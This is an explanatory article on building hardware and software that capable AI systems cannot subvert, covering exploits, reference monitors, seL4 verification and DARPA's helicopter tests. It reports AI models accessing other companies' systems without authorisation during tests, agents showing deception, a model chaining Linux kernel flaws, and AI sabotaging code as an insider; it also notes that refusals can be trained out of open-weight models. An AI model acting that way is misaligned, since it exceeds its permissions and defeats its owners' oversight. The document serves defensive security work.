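# Infrastructure that AI systems cannot subvert: design principles for hardware and software

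## How computers are broken into and what AI has changed

In computer security, subversion means covertly changing a system, at any point in its life, so that it serves someone other than its owners while appearing to work normally. Power grids, water systems, hospitals, banks and the data centres that run AI models all depend on computers that somebody could subvert. Some engineers are looking for ways to build these computers, the networks between them and the machines they control so that a very capable AI, acting on its own or for a person, can neither take them over nor quietly alter what they do. Most of their techniques come from ordinary computer security and were developed before modern AI, to stop human attackers.

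### The layers of a computer

A computer is a stack of layers, each relying on the one beneath it. The bottom layer is the hardware, which includes the processor, the memory chips and the other devices on the circuit board. The next layer is firmware, the low-level software that controls a device and stays in the device's own memory when the power is off. Firmware starts the machine and then loads the operating system. The core of the operating system is the kernel, which controls memory and hardware and separates programs from one another. Applications sit at the top and range from web browsers to the program that opens a valve in a waterworks. Data centres usually add a hypervisor underneath the kernel. The hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. Each virtual machine has its own kernel and applications, as if it were a whole computer.

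The processor enforces part of this order by running code in one of two modes. In unrestricted mode, code can access any memory and any device. In restricted mode, the dangerous instructions do not work. The kernel runs in unrestricted mode and applications run in restricted mode, so an application has to go through the kernel to read a file or send a message. A hypervisor controls guest kernels in a similar way. According to lecture slides from the University of Cambridge, it intercepts each guest kernel's privileged instructions, checks that they are safe, and keeps its own copy of the tables that map the guest's memory to physical memory. This lets two customers share a machine without reading each other's data, provided that the hypervisor is sound.

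Control of a lower layer gives control of everything above it. An application uses memory through a range of addresses, and the kernel decides where each address leads. Whoever controls the kernel can therefore feed the application any contents they like, and the application cannot check them because it has no other route to the memory. King, Chen and colleagues write in *SubVirt* that, in general, lower layers implement the abstractions that upper layers depend on. A security program that runs above the attacker's code can therefore inspect only what that code passes up to it.

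For this reason, attackers and defenders have spent decades moving into lower layers of the system. Early intruders replaced ordinary programs, such as the one that lists running processes, with versions that hid their own processes. Defenders caught these easily, so intruders moved into the kernel, and defenders followed them. When both sides are in the kernel, neither has a built-in advantage. King and colleagues then demonstrated an attack from below the kernel. They inserted a hypervisor beneath existing installations of Windows XP and Linux, which turned each original system into a guest, and detection software inside the guest could no longer see the malicious code.

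Firmware lies lower still. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft from NIST, the American standards institute, says that a single machine may contain tens or hundreds of small controllers with their own programmable firmware. Network cards, disks, and some power supplies and fans have them. In many laptops, the first chip to run any code is the one that manages the keyboard and battery, and it holds the main processor back until it is ready. Different companies often make these parts, and their owners seldom maintain them. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) notes that a device may get few or no firmware updates in its lifetime.

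*LoJax* (2018), a report by the security company ESET, described the first known real-world use of malicious code in the firmware that starts a computer's main processor. A hacking group known as Sednit had aimed it at government organisations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk can clear an ordinary infection but not this kind, because the start-up firmware usually sits in a separate chip on the circuit board. Below firmware there is only the hardware, and software can examine the chip it runs on only by using that same chip.

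### A vulnerability, an exploit and a patch

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owners did not intend. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw, and a patch is a software change that removes it.

Suppose a program asks for a user's name and sets aside 16 bytes of memory for it, enough for 16 letters, but the programmer forgot to check the name's length. The next eight bytes of memory hold the address of the instruction the processor should run once it has stored the name. "Maria" fits in the 16 bytes, but the last eight letters of a 24-letter name overwrite the address. If those letters are random, the program will probably crash. An attacker instead chooses letters that form the address of instructions that suit the attacker, and the processor runs those next. The 24-letter name is the exploit. The patch is one line of code that rejects any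 name longer than 16 bytes.

Real exploits are harder to build than this, since modern systems guard against this trick and an attacker may need to exploit several flaws in a row. A successful exploit still gives the attacker whatever rights the program had, which may be very little for a small application and is nearly everything for a kernel.

Programmers call this flaw a buffer overflow. It violates memory safety, the guarantee that a program reads and writes only the memory it is allowed to use. The *Secure by Design Alert* from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and the FBI calls buffer overflows "unforgivable defects" because programmers have long known how to prevent them, above all by using languages that manage memory automatically. They persist because rewriting old code takes a lot of work, and because using a safe language in one part of a product does not fix an unsafe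 library in another. CISA adds that intruders often use such flaws to enter an organisation's network and then move to other parts of it.

Writing a patch is often easier than getting it installed. A patch does not protect a machine until the owner installs it, and before then an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

### Keys, hashes, signatures and proofs

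A handful of mathematical tools come up in almost every defence against such attacks.

A cryptographic key is a number, too long to guess, that a computer uses to scramble data or prove its identity. Keys often come in pairs, with a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner publishes. Some computers store their secret keys in a dedicated security chip, away from ordinary software.

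A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash, and for a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Comparing two hashes is therefore enough to detect a change in a very large program.

A digital signature combines a private key with the hash of a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Manufacturers use signatures so that their devices accept firmware updates only from them.

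A signature proves where a program came from but doesn't prove that the program is secure. In July 2026, researchers at ESET reported that eleven old start-up programs with valid Microsoft signatures had exploitable flaws. An attacker could use these programs to run unapproved code during start-up on most modern machines, which the signature check is meant to prevent (The Hacker News, *11 Old Microsoft-Signed Linux UEFI Shims Could Let Attackers Bypass Secure Boot*, 2026).

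A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must and must not do. For the program with the 16-byte name, part of the specification might be that no input, however long, makes the program write outside the space set aside for the name.

Formal verification means producing a machine-checked proof that a program satisfies its specification. The proof is a chain of logical steps, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each one. A 16-byte input has 2^128 possible values (about 3 × 10^38), and testing can try only a tiny fraction of them. A proof covers them all, but only for the properties in the specification.

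### Few, slow and expensive attackers

Most of the world's software has no such proof behind it and contains flaws that nobody has found yet. It has still been tolerably safe, largely because finding and exploiting flaws took scarce human labour. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) describes how a sophisticated exploit needed deep expertise and sometimes months of work, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used generic tools against thousands. Defenders who stacked several layers of protection assumed that no attacker would have the resources to get through every layer at every target.

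A little arithmetic shows how much this bet depended on price. Let F be the cost of building an exploit, N the number of places where it could work, p the chance of success at each and v what a success is worth to the attacker. Leaving aside the small cost of each attempt, the attack pays when

N × p × v > F.

An obscure control program might run at three sites, each worth $10,000 to a criminal. If an expert would charge $40,000 to develop an exploit that works half the time, the expected return of $15,000 doesn't cover the cost. If an AI agent can do the work for $500, the attack is profitable even if it succeeds at only one site in twenty, because the expected return is $1,500. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Zhuo and colleagues insist that an agent need not be an expert hacker to be an effective attacker. Popular software has always drawn attacks because it runs in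 so many places. Embedded devices and niche or barely maintained programs lose the most from this change because their obscurity used to protect them. A fair amount of infrastructure relies on such components, and an attacker who breaks into one may be able to move on to something more sensitive.

AI also increases the number of possible attackers. Learning to break into computers used to take a degree or years of study, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with weak security, argues that AI lets people with neither carry out attacks. It also predicts that attacks will become harder to trace, which would embolden people now deterred by the risk of getting caught.

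AI can shorten the time between a break-in and the harm it causes. An intruder does little harm until they have worked out what is worth stealing or breaking, and that delay used to give defenders a chance to notice. An AI agent can read a victim's documents and adapt as it goes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a security company's demonstration in which an AI system extracted data in a tiny fraction of the time that similar attacks took before. The demonstration was staged, so it shows what is feasible but is weaker evidence of what criminals routinely achieve.

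Some of this was still a forecast in February 2026, when Zhuo and colleagues wrote that agents might not routinely discover previously unknown flaws. Within months, however, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Steffenson, in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, an opinion piece from Idaho National Laboratory, takes the disclosure as a sign that far more people can now do work that once needed a state's resources and months of preparation. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling about every four months.

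Developers try to make their models refuse to attack, which probably stops many casual users. But an attacker can download an open-weight model (one whose internal parameters are public), remove the refusals with a small amount of further training, and run it privately. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders should run attacking agents against their own systems before attackers do, and fix the flaws the agents find.

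That would help, but defenders would still have to keep pace with attackers. Steffenson wants the functions that must not fail to be protected in a way that doesn't depend on keeping pace, through designs that limit what any attacker can reach and how much damage a successful attack can do. A defence that works by wasting an expert's time gets weaker as that time gets cheaper, but a mechanical valve that releases pressure whatever the computer commands remains just as strong, as does a program that really lacks the flaw an attacker would need.

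### Outsider and insider

So far the AI has been an outsider. It works for a criminal, a government or conceivably itself, and it can act only through the attack surface, which is every place where an attacker can send input to a system or influence it.

AI can also be an insider threat, because organisations use it to work on the infrastructure itself. A model runs on the same stack of layers as any other program, so if it found a flaw in the kernel or hypervisor beneath it, it could attack from behind any internet-facing defences. A model that writes code could deliberately leave out the length check in the example above to create a way into a product, and a reviewer who noticed could not easily tell sabotage from a mistake. A model that operates a system, with passwords and permission to change settings, may not need an exploit at all. An outsider who manages to steer an organisation's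 own AI agent can also use everything that agent is allowed to access.

Largely the same skills that make a model useful inside an organisation would make it dangerous there. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that people use the model more autonomously than any earlier one, and that its strength in software and security work makes it better at getting around restrictions. The company judged the overall risk very low, though higher than for previous models. It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring and security processes, and said that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

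In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had accessed other companies' systems without authorisation during tests (Harvard Gazette, *When AI goes rogue*). Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported in August that a British safety evaluation had found further unauthorised actions online by agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

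## What it means to trust infrastructure against an AI adversary

Security engineers call a part of a system trusted if the system's security fails when that part fails, and trustworthy if there is good evidence that it will not fail. An AI model that sets the valves at a waterworks is therefore trusted, whether or not it is trustworthy. The laptop chip that manages the keyboard and battery is also trusted, because it runs before the main processor and could interfere with everything afterwards, but hardly any owner has evidence about the code inside it. A well-checked calculator program with no access to anything important is trustworthy but not trusted, because the system's security doesn't depend on it.

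The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and people whose failure would break a given security property, so it changes with the property. Suppose a manufacturer keeps a server in a locked room to sign its firmware updates. The server holds the private key, and staff send it files over the network and get signatures back. If the property is that the key never leaves the server, the base includes the signing program, the compiler that translated it into machine instructions, the kernel, the processor and everyone who can open the room. It doesn't include the network cable, because cutting the cable stops the signing but doesn't release the key. The cable is part of the base if the property is that the factory can get a signature at any hour.

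### The reference monitor

The idea of gathering the security-critical parts into one small mechanism is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that advised the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Users could write and run their own programs, so the panel had to assume that one of them was hostile and already had access to the system. Commercial systems could not cope with such a user because their designers had planned for accidents, not attacks. The panel saw little chance of adding security afterwards.

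The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. The list amounts to a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and entries such as "read" or "write".

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the monitor can make it approve anything.
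- The system must always invoke it. Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the "security apparatus" and has to be as tamper-proof and as easy to analyse as the monitor.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The report applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the day. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that check switched off. Programs had to call the operating system to read a disk, for example, so the computer did not always invoke the check. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times. Today's Linux kernel is far larger,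 with tens of millions of lines of code.

The panel acknowledged that a reference monitor assumes that the system has identified each user correctly, that guards and locks protect the machine, that nobody interferes with the communication lines, and that the hardware works. The panel also warned that a compiler could insert a backdoor, and asked for compilers that experts had certified or whose output they could check independently.

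### Subversion as a separate threat

In the 1972 report, a user "subverts" a system by writing a program that defeats its controls. Philip Myers defined the word more narrowly in a 1980 thesis, quoted in *Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare*, as the "covert and methodical undermining of internal and external controls over a system lifetime" that gives someone unauthorised or undetected access. Myers distinguished subversion, in which the attacker creates a flaw, from penetration, in which the attacker exploits an existing one, and from inadvertent disclosure, which is accidental. A subverter can plant the flaw during design, programming, delivery or maintenance, and someone else may use it years later.

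Subversion doesn't take exceptional skill. In a student project, Emory Anderson added eleven lines of code to a version of Linux, scattered over several places. A single malformed network packet switched the hidden function on or off. In demonstrations in the early 1970s, a manufacturer could not find planted code even after the testers told it the code was there and how it worked.

Ordinary testing is almost useless against a hidden trigger. Anderson and colleagues borrow Edsger Dijkstra's example of a sealed box that adds two 72-bit numbers. If a subverter has made it give a wrong answer for one pair, a tester may have to try up to 2^144 pairs, about 2 × 10^43, to find it. They are nearly as doubtful about reading source code, but they wrote before AI models could read whole programs closely, so their judgement may be too pessimistic today. Even a perfect reader of the source code, though,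 can't find something that a subverter added only to the compiled program.

Suspicion alone can also do damage. The same paper retells, without independent confirmation, a 2004 press account in which the United States let the Soviet Union acquire doctored pipeline controls that passed inspection and later caused a huge explosion. In the account, Soviet engineers then stopped or delayed other work because they could no longer rely on any of the technology their country had stolen. Most of that equipment may have worked, but they no longer had evidence that it would.

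### The form of a security claim

Companies often hire a team to try to break into their systems. Anderson pointed out that if the team fails, the only honest conclusion is that the system's security is "unknown", because the result depends on who was on the team. (No such team had yet failed in 1972.) A claim that an owner can rely on has to cover every attacker of a certain kind:

For every adversary in class A, under assumptions X, property P holds.

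Class A is the adversary model, an explicit statement of what the attacker can reach, know, compute and physically do. For the signing server, the claim might be:

- P: nobody outside the server learns the private key.
- A: anyone who can send the server any messages they like and read the replies. They know the full design and have a billion computers for a century. They cannot measure how long a reply takes, run programs on the server or enter the room.
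- X: the processor works as its manual describes, and the signing program is the one that the engineers analysed. The program picks a fresh, unpredictable number for each signature. Nobody knows a practical way to work out a private key from its public key and signatures.

Suppose the engineers have proved that, under these assumptions, the server's replies reveal nothing useful about the key. The claim then holds, but small changes to A or X can make it false.

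| Change to A or X | Does P still hold? |
|---|---|
| The attacker is far more intelligent but has the same access and computing power | Yes, as long as X stays true |
| The attacker can time the replies | Unproved: signing might take slightly longer for some keys |
| The attacker can run a program on the same processor | Unproved: shared hardware can leak information |
| The attacker can open the machine | Probably not: the attacker may read the key from the chips |
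| The server uses a "fresh" number twice | No: two signatures are enough to calculate the key |

The last row takes only school algebra. In Schnorr signatures, a common type, each signature includes a number s = k + e × d. Here d is the private key, k is the fresh secret number, and e is a number that anyone can work out from the message and the rest of the signature. (Real systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, which doesn't affect the argument.) One signature is safe because k hides d. But if the server signs two messages with the same k, subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

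s₁ − s₂ = (e₁ − e₂) × d, so d = (s₁ − s₂) / (e₁ − e₂).

If d = 7, k = 20, and the two values of e are 3 and 5, then the two values of s are 41 and 55. The values of s differ by 14 and the values of e differ by 2, so the key is 14 / 2 = 7.

This form of claim suits an AI adversary because the engineers' proof (first row of the table) covers every message that anyone could send, including messages nobody has thought of. Even a cleverer attacker can only send a message that the proof already covers. But such an attacker could still make an assumption in X false, for example by discovering a mathematical shortcut or talking a guard into opening the room. When the adversary is an AI, assumptions that a clever attacker could make false deserve the most suspicion.

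The property P needs the same care. An attacker who can get the server to sign a malicious update doesn't need the key, so the manufacturer also needs a property that covers who may request a signature.

### Defences that slow and defences that exclude

Many common protections can't support a claim of this kind because they only make an attack take more effort, for example by keeping the design secret, adding tedious obstacles or slowing the attacker down. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder (1975), is a classic list of security principles. A summary of it, *Protection of Information*, includes the "work factor", the idea that breaking in need only be hard enough to deter intruders, and also rejects reliance on a secret design.

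*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model got past two such obstacles in Linux. Publicly known flaws gave Mythos Preview a way to read the kernel's memory one byte at a time. One defence loads the kernel at a random address so that an attacker doesn't know where anything is. The model got past it by reading eight bytes from a table that always sits at the same address. The other defence blocks copying from the parts of memory that hold the kernel's most sensitive records, so the model read from three kinds of memory that the defence doesn't block. One of these, the kernel's scratch space for the request in progress, held an address the model needed. The model then used another flaw to take full control of the machine. The work took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

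The random address only made an attack take more effort, and it was worthless once the model had read that table. The copying check did rule something out, but a defence of that kind is only as useful as the property it guarantees. The model never broke the check's rule, which covered only certain records, whereas the machine's owner wanted to stop ordinary users from taking control.

Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and it withheld most details because over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. However, the British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement over earlier models on multi-step simulated attacks.

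Defences that only make an attack laborious lose value as attackers become more intelligent, faster or more numerous. A clever attacker can often work out a secret design from how the system behaves, because designers have reasons for their choices, but a random key involves no such reasoning to reconstruct. Defences that rely on chance weaken as attackers make more attempts. If an attacker has to guess which of 512 positions a program occupies, and the program moves after each wrong guess, one attempt works 0.2% of the time, but a thousand attempts succeed at least once 86% of the time.

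Strictly speaking, a cryptographic key also only slows an attacker down. But a billion computers each trying a billion keys a second for a century would have about one chance in a hundred billion of finding a particular 128-bit key. As long as nobody finds a much better method than guessing, engineers can treat such a key as impossible to guess.

A faster attacker shortens any delay that comes from tedious work. But if a signing server waits 48 hours before every signature and notifies two people of the request, thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait, provided that the attacker can't change the server's clock or program. How much the delay protects the owner still depends on whether those two people would recognise a bad request.

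Existing obstacles are still worth keeping because they stop weaker attackers and may delay a capable one if an assumption in X turns out to be false. But an owner who faces a capable AI shouldn't count them as part of the security claim, however many there are, unless at least one would stop the AI outright.

### What limits a superhuman attacker

A theorem that no message can make a program reveal its key holds even if the attacker has superhuman intelligence. But the theorem is about a mathematical description of the program and machine, and the attacker can look for places where the real machine differs from that description.

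Computation is finite too. An attacker with every computer on Earth could not try all the inputs to Dijkstra's adder, although one who found a pattern might not need to. Attackers are also limited by physical access, because a command has to reach a machine somehow, and software on a distant computer can't turn a screwdriver. However, an AI can pay a person to do that or trick them into it, and a machine with no network connection may still accept a memory stick.

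An AI adversary is not limited by human patience. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone on the network crash the machine, along with several dozen other problems. In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, it found a 16-year-old flaw that human reviewers and automated testing had missed.

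It is also unsafe to assume that an attacker will use only known methods. According to the same report, the model found new flaws but mostly combined techniques that experts already understood. That is weak reassurance, and most human attackers don't invent techniques either, according to the report. A claim that a system resists every known attack is out of date once somebody invents another. The claim about the signing server doesn't depend on a list of attacks, because it rests on limits to what the attacker can reach.

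### Hard cases

A system that nobody has broken may be one that nobody has seriously attacked. *Input to the Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity* (Gittins and Kelson, 2016) quotes Brian Snow, a former technical director at the US National Security Agency, who told owners that their systems kept working because of the "sufferance" of their opponents, not the expertise of their staff. Gittins and Kelson were selling secure designs, so they had a reason to pick alarming quotations, but the logic is sound. A clean record is evidence only about the attackers who have tried so far. OpenBSD had a good record and years of expert attention, and it still had the flaw. By the definition above, a system with only a clean record as evidence may be secure, but it isn't yet trustworthy.

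Attacks that deceive an operator are harder to classify. Suppose an attacker forges an email from the head of engineering, and an employee sends a malicious update to the signing server. The server signs it, and every part has worked as designed. The claim that the key is safe remains true. But the manufacturer presumably also wanted the server to sign only updates it meant to release. The trusted computing base for that property includes the employee, who failed, so proving more theorems about the server would not have helped.

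A secure system can also serve a bad owner, so a claim that a system is trustworthy has to specify for whom, and engineering alone can't settle that. A surveillance network that works as its dictator intends has not been subverted, and good engineering makes it harder for anyone else to stop. Anderson's reference monitor enforces whatever permissions an outside authority sets, and it cannot check whether that authority should be setting them. If an AI gained the legitimate power to set permissions, every layer below would enforce its choices too, and the former owners might find the system as hard to take back as the dictator's network is to stop.

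### Reliability and alignment

Reliability concerns failures that nobody intends. If each of two pump controllers fails on one day in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail together on about one day in a million. An attacker with an exploit for the software that both controllers run can stop both on any chosen day. In another passage that Gittins and Kelson quote, Snow complained that the security industry had not grasped how much design has to change when the main threat is malice rather than benign failure. A subverted chip may be very reliable, since a subverter wants it to pass every test until the trigger arrives. A signing server that crashes every week but never leaks its key is unreliable, yet it can be trustworthy for keeping the key secret.

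An AI's alignment is also separate from the trustworthiness of its infrastructure. A model is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend. An intruder who subverts the computer running an aligned model can still change the model's instructions or output. Trustworthy infrastructure limits what a misaligned model can reach, but does not change its goals. Most designs in this field treat the AI as a member of class A, so that the security claim holds regardless of the model's goals.

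That works only while the model stays outside the trusted computing base. If nothing else prevents a dangerous valve setting, the waterworks model is inside the base, and its alignment is one of the assumptions in X. With a mechanical stop that keeps the valve within safe limits, the water would be safe from a bad valve setting even if the model were misaligned, so the model would be outside the base for that property. It could still waste water or shut off the supply.

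## Software proved to do what its specification says

The security claim for the signing server rested on a proof about its program. Engineers have produced such proofs for real software, most famously for seL4, an operating-system kernel. Researchers in Australia finished proving its C code correct in July 2009. A kernel is a sensible place to start because it runs in the processor's unrestricted mode, so the software running on top of it cannot limit the damage from its mistakes.

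seL4 is a microkernel, which means that its designers kept only the functions that need unrestricted mode. It shares out memory and processor time, passes messages between programs and enforces who may use what. File systems, network software and device drivers (the programs that control hardware such as network cards) run above it in restricted mode. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2010), in *seL4*, reported a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, the low-level instructions for one type of processor. Heiser (2026), in a later article also called *seL4*, puts the current size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines. Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough for people to analyse completely, and seL4 is about that small.

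### Refinement

The proof connects three descriptions of the same kernel. Their treatment of one decision, which program runs next, shows how they differ:

- The abstract specification describes what the kernel does but not how. Here it allows the kernel to pick any program that is ready to run, or to idle.
- The executable specification fills in the method. Each program has a priority, and programs of equal priority take turns.
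- The C code does the same with the pointers and arrays that make it fast.

One description refines another if everything the first can do is something the second allows. Writing B(M) for the set of all possible behaviours of a description M, the team proved that

B(C code) ⊆ B(executable specification) ⊆ B(abstract specification).

The C code therefore refines the abstract specification. Where the specification allows several options, the code may take any of them but can't do anything else.

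A kernel may run for years and receive any sequence of requests, so nobody could check its behaviours one at a time. The team used forward simulation. They defined when a state of the code matches a state of the specification, then proved that if the two match, then for any step the code can take, the specification allows a step after which they match again. If the two match at the start, they therefore match after every step.

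The model lets user programs change any memory they can access, in any way, between requests to the kernel. The proof therefore covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. The adversary class A in the security claim includes every program that anyone could run on the kernel.

### An overflow that nobody listed

A toy example shows how such a proof catches a flaw that its authors never thought about. Suppose a pump controller stores up to four sensor readings and a pressure limit. Its specification has a list of readings, a number called the limit, and two requests:

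- put(x): if the list has fewer than four readings, add x and reply "ok". Otherwise change nothing and reply "full".
- show: reply with the limit.

The program stores up to four readings in memory cells m[0] to m[3], the limit in the next cell, m[4], and the number of readings in a separate counter, n. The relation R holds when n equals the length of the list and is at most 4, the first n cells contain the readings in order, and m[4] equals the limit.

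A correct program checks that n is below 4 before it writes x to m[n] and adds one to n. The proof that R still holds afterward has two cases. If n is below 4, the write goes to one of m[0] to m[3], so the limit does not change. The counter is still at most 4, and both sides reply "ok". If n is 4, neither side changes anything and both reply "full".

Suppose a careless programmer writes x to m[n] first and then checks n to choose the reply. Every reply to put is still right, so a tester who only tried put would notice nothing. But if the limit is 60 and an attacker sends 250 as the fifth reading, the program writes 250 over the limit. The proof then fails, because R requires m[4] to be 60. No other R would work either, because the program now answers show with 250, and the specification, which never mentions overflows or memory cells, allows only 60.

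Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in 2026 that proofs of correctness exclude whole families of attacks in this way, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. His argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Engineers have proved that a system never departs from its specification, whatever input it receives.
2. Suppose that an attacker could still get the system to run code of the attacker's choice.
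3. The attacker picks some behaviour that the specification forbids and sends a program that produces it.
4. The system has now departed from its specification, which contradicts the first step. The attacker therefore can't have had that power.

Even a weak specification can rule out attacks that run arbitrary code. Chlipala imagines an internet service that adds positive numbers, with a specification that requires only that its answers be positive. An attacker who could run any code on the service could make it answer zero, which would violate the specification, so proving that the service meets the specification rules out such an attack. Specification writers can therefore describe what the system should do without listing attacks.

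Chlipala notes that specialists already knew the idea, and Klein and colleagues had drawn similar conclusions about seL4. If their assumptions hold, the kernel has no buffer overflows, never runs injected code, never follows an invalid pointer, and never gets stuck while handling a request.

For the argument to work, the specification must forbid something that the attacker's code could do, as almost any useful specification does. It must also cover whatever the owner cares about, which is harder. Suppose the pump's specification described only the replies to put and left out the limit. An engineer could then prove that the careless program satisfies it, despite the overflow. Chlipala's conclusion would still be true, because an attacker who can change one number can't run arbitrary code, but the attacker could still raise the pressure limit to 250. If m[4] had instead held the address of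 the next instruction, as in the earlier example of the 16-byte name, the attacker could also have made the replies to put go wrong, and even the weak specification would have exposed the flaw.

Chlipala argues more broadly that if an attacker can corrupt a system's stored data or sensor readings, then either those didn't matter or the attacker can use them to break the specification. That holds for what matters to the specification, but the specification may leave out things the owner cares about. He accepts that people sometimes forget a whole dimension, such as secrets that leak through timing. He also expects a superintelligent AI to have too much freedom of action for any concise specification to describe. This approach can protect the software around an AI model from takeover, but it can't show that the model's own decisions are good.

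### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

A kernel that follows its specification can still be insecure if the specification is flawed, so the seL4 researchers later proved that the specification isolates programs from one another.

The owner of a system first writes a policy that lists which component may read, change or send messages to which other. The kernel enforces it through capability tokens. A capability token is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants limited rights to it. Suppose that a waterworks computer runs a camera program and a valve program, and the policy lets the camera program send messages to the valve program but nothing more. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the seL4 researchers, explains what the proofs then guarantee:

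- The camera program can never gain more rights than the policy gives it.
- Integrity: the camera program can change only its own data, the valve program's message buffer, and whether the valve program is waiting for a message.
- Confidentiality: the camera program can't learn anything about the valve program without permission, except possibly through timing.

Refinement alone doesn't guarantee confidentiality. If a specification lets the kernel return either 0 or 1, code that returns one bit of a secret key still refines it. A proof of confidentiality has to rule out such choices, and the seL4 proof also puts stricter conditions on how the owner sets up the system.

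Availability means that one program can't deprive another of resources. According to Heiser, seL4 achieves this for memory because the kernel has no memory pool of its own that programs could exhaust. If a program needs the kernel to keep a record, for example of a new communication channel, it has to supply the memory from its own share. Processor time is harder to guarantee and requires an extra set of features to cap how much time each task may use, which the developers call mixed-criticality scheduling.

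All of this concerns the C code, but the processor runs the binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that code. The seL4 team uses GCC, a compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Heiser considers it likely to have bugs, and the rules of C are ambiguous enough that GCC might give a line a different meaning from the one assumed in the proof. The team therefore built separate tools that compare each binary with the C code, using the meaning assumed in the proof, and prove that the two behave alike. If a binary passes, the compiler is no longer part of the trusted computing base, because a compiler bug that made the binary behave differently would have made the check fail.

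### Effort and coverage

The team wrote the proof in Isabelle, a program in which people supply the steps of an argument and a small core checks each one. In 2010 the proof was 200,000 lines long and had taken about 20 person-years. Around nine of those years went into tools and libraries that other projects could use, and 11 into proof work specific to seL4. Designing and writing the kernel took about 30 person-months. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, according to Heiser.

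When the team compared the executable specification with the C code, they found 160 bugs, only 16 of which had been caught by testing, early use and automatic code analysis. Most were slips such as typing errors, but many could crash the kernel or open a security hole. The earlier comparison of the two specifications had led to about 500 changes, roughly half of them because of errors in the design or its algorithms. So the specifications contained mistakes too, and the team found many of them by trying to prove things about the specifications.

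A proof covers only the version of the code that the team analysed. One optimisation changed less than 5% of the code but violated assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. Local changes required much less proof work.

Each proof also applies to a particular configuration, meaning a processor family and a set of features. The seL4 Foundation lists these configurations in *Verified Configurations*. Its *seL4 News* reports two more proofs completed in 2026, one of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm and one of correct code for mixed-criticality scheduling on RISC-V. Trustworthy Systems, the group that created the kernel, says in *The seL4 verification project* that the binary check works for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V.

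| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, as a hypervisor | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, as a hypervisor | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with mixed-criticality scheduling | Yes, since 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except for one optimised route | No | No |

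Phones and many embedded devices use Arm chips, while a large share of servers use x86. The data centres that run AI models would therefore often have the least coverage from the proofs, and the x86 proof doesn't cover seL4 running as a hypervisor. The proofs also apply only to a kernel running on a single processor core, and nearly every modern computer has several.

### The unmanned helicopter

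DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested this approach on real vehicles in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, or HACMS. One was the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, DARPA's red team, a group of professional attackers, broke into the original version and gained enough control to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

The helicopter's flight computer flies it, and its mission computer communicates with the ground station and handles the camera. The mission computer originally ran one large program on Linux. Boeing's engineers, who did most of the redesign, first moved that program into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the program into isolated parts. They then rewrote the parts that handle communication, encryption and the mission as small programs that run directly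 on seL4. The camera software stayed in a Linux virtual machine, which could send data to the mission program and do little else.

The red team then got all the code and documentation, access to all external communication, and full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine, as though they had already broken into it. In February 2017, the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance both attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept operating safely and the pilot never touched the controls.

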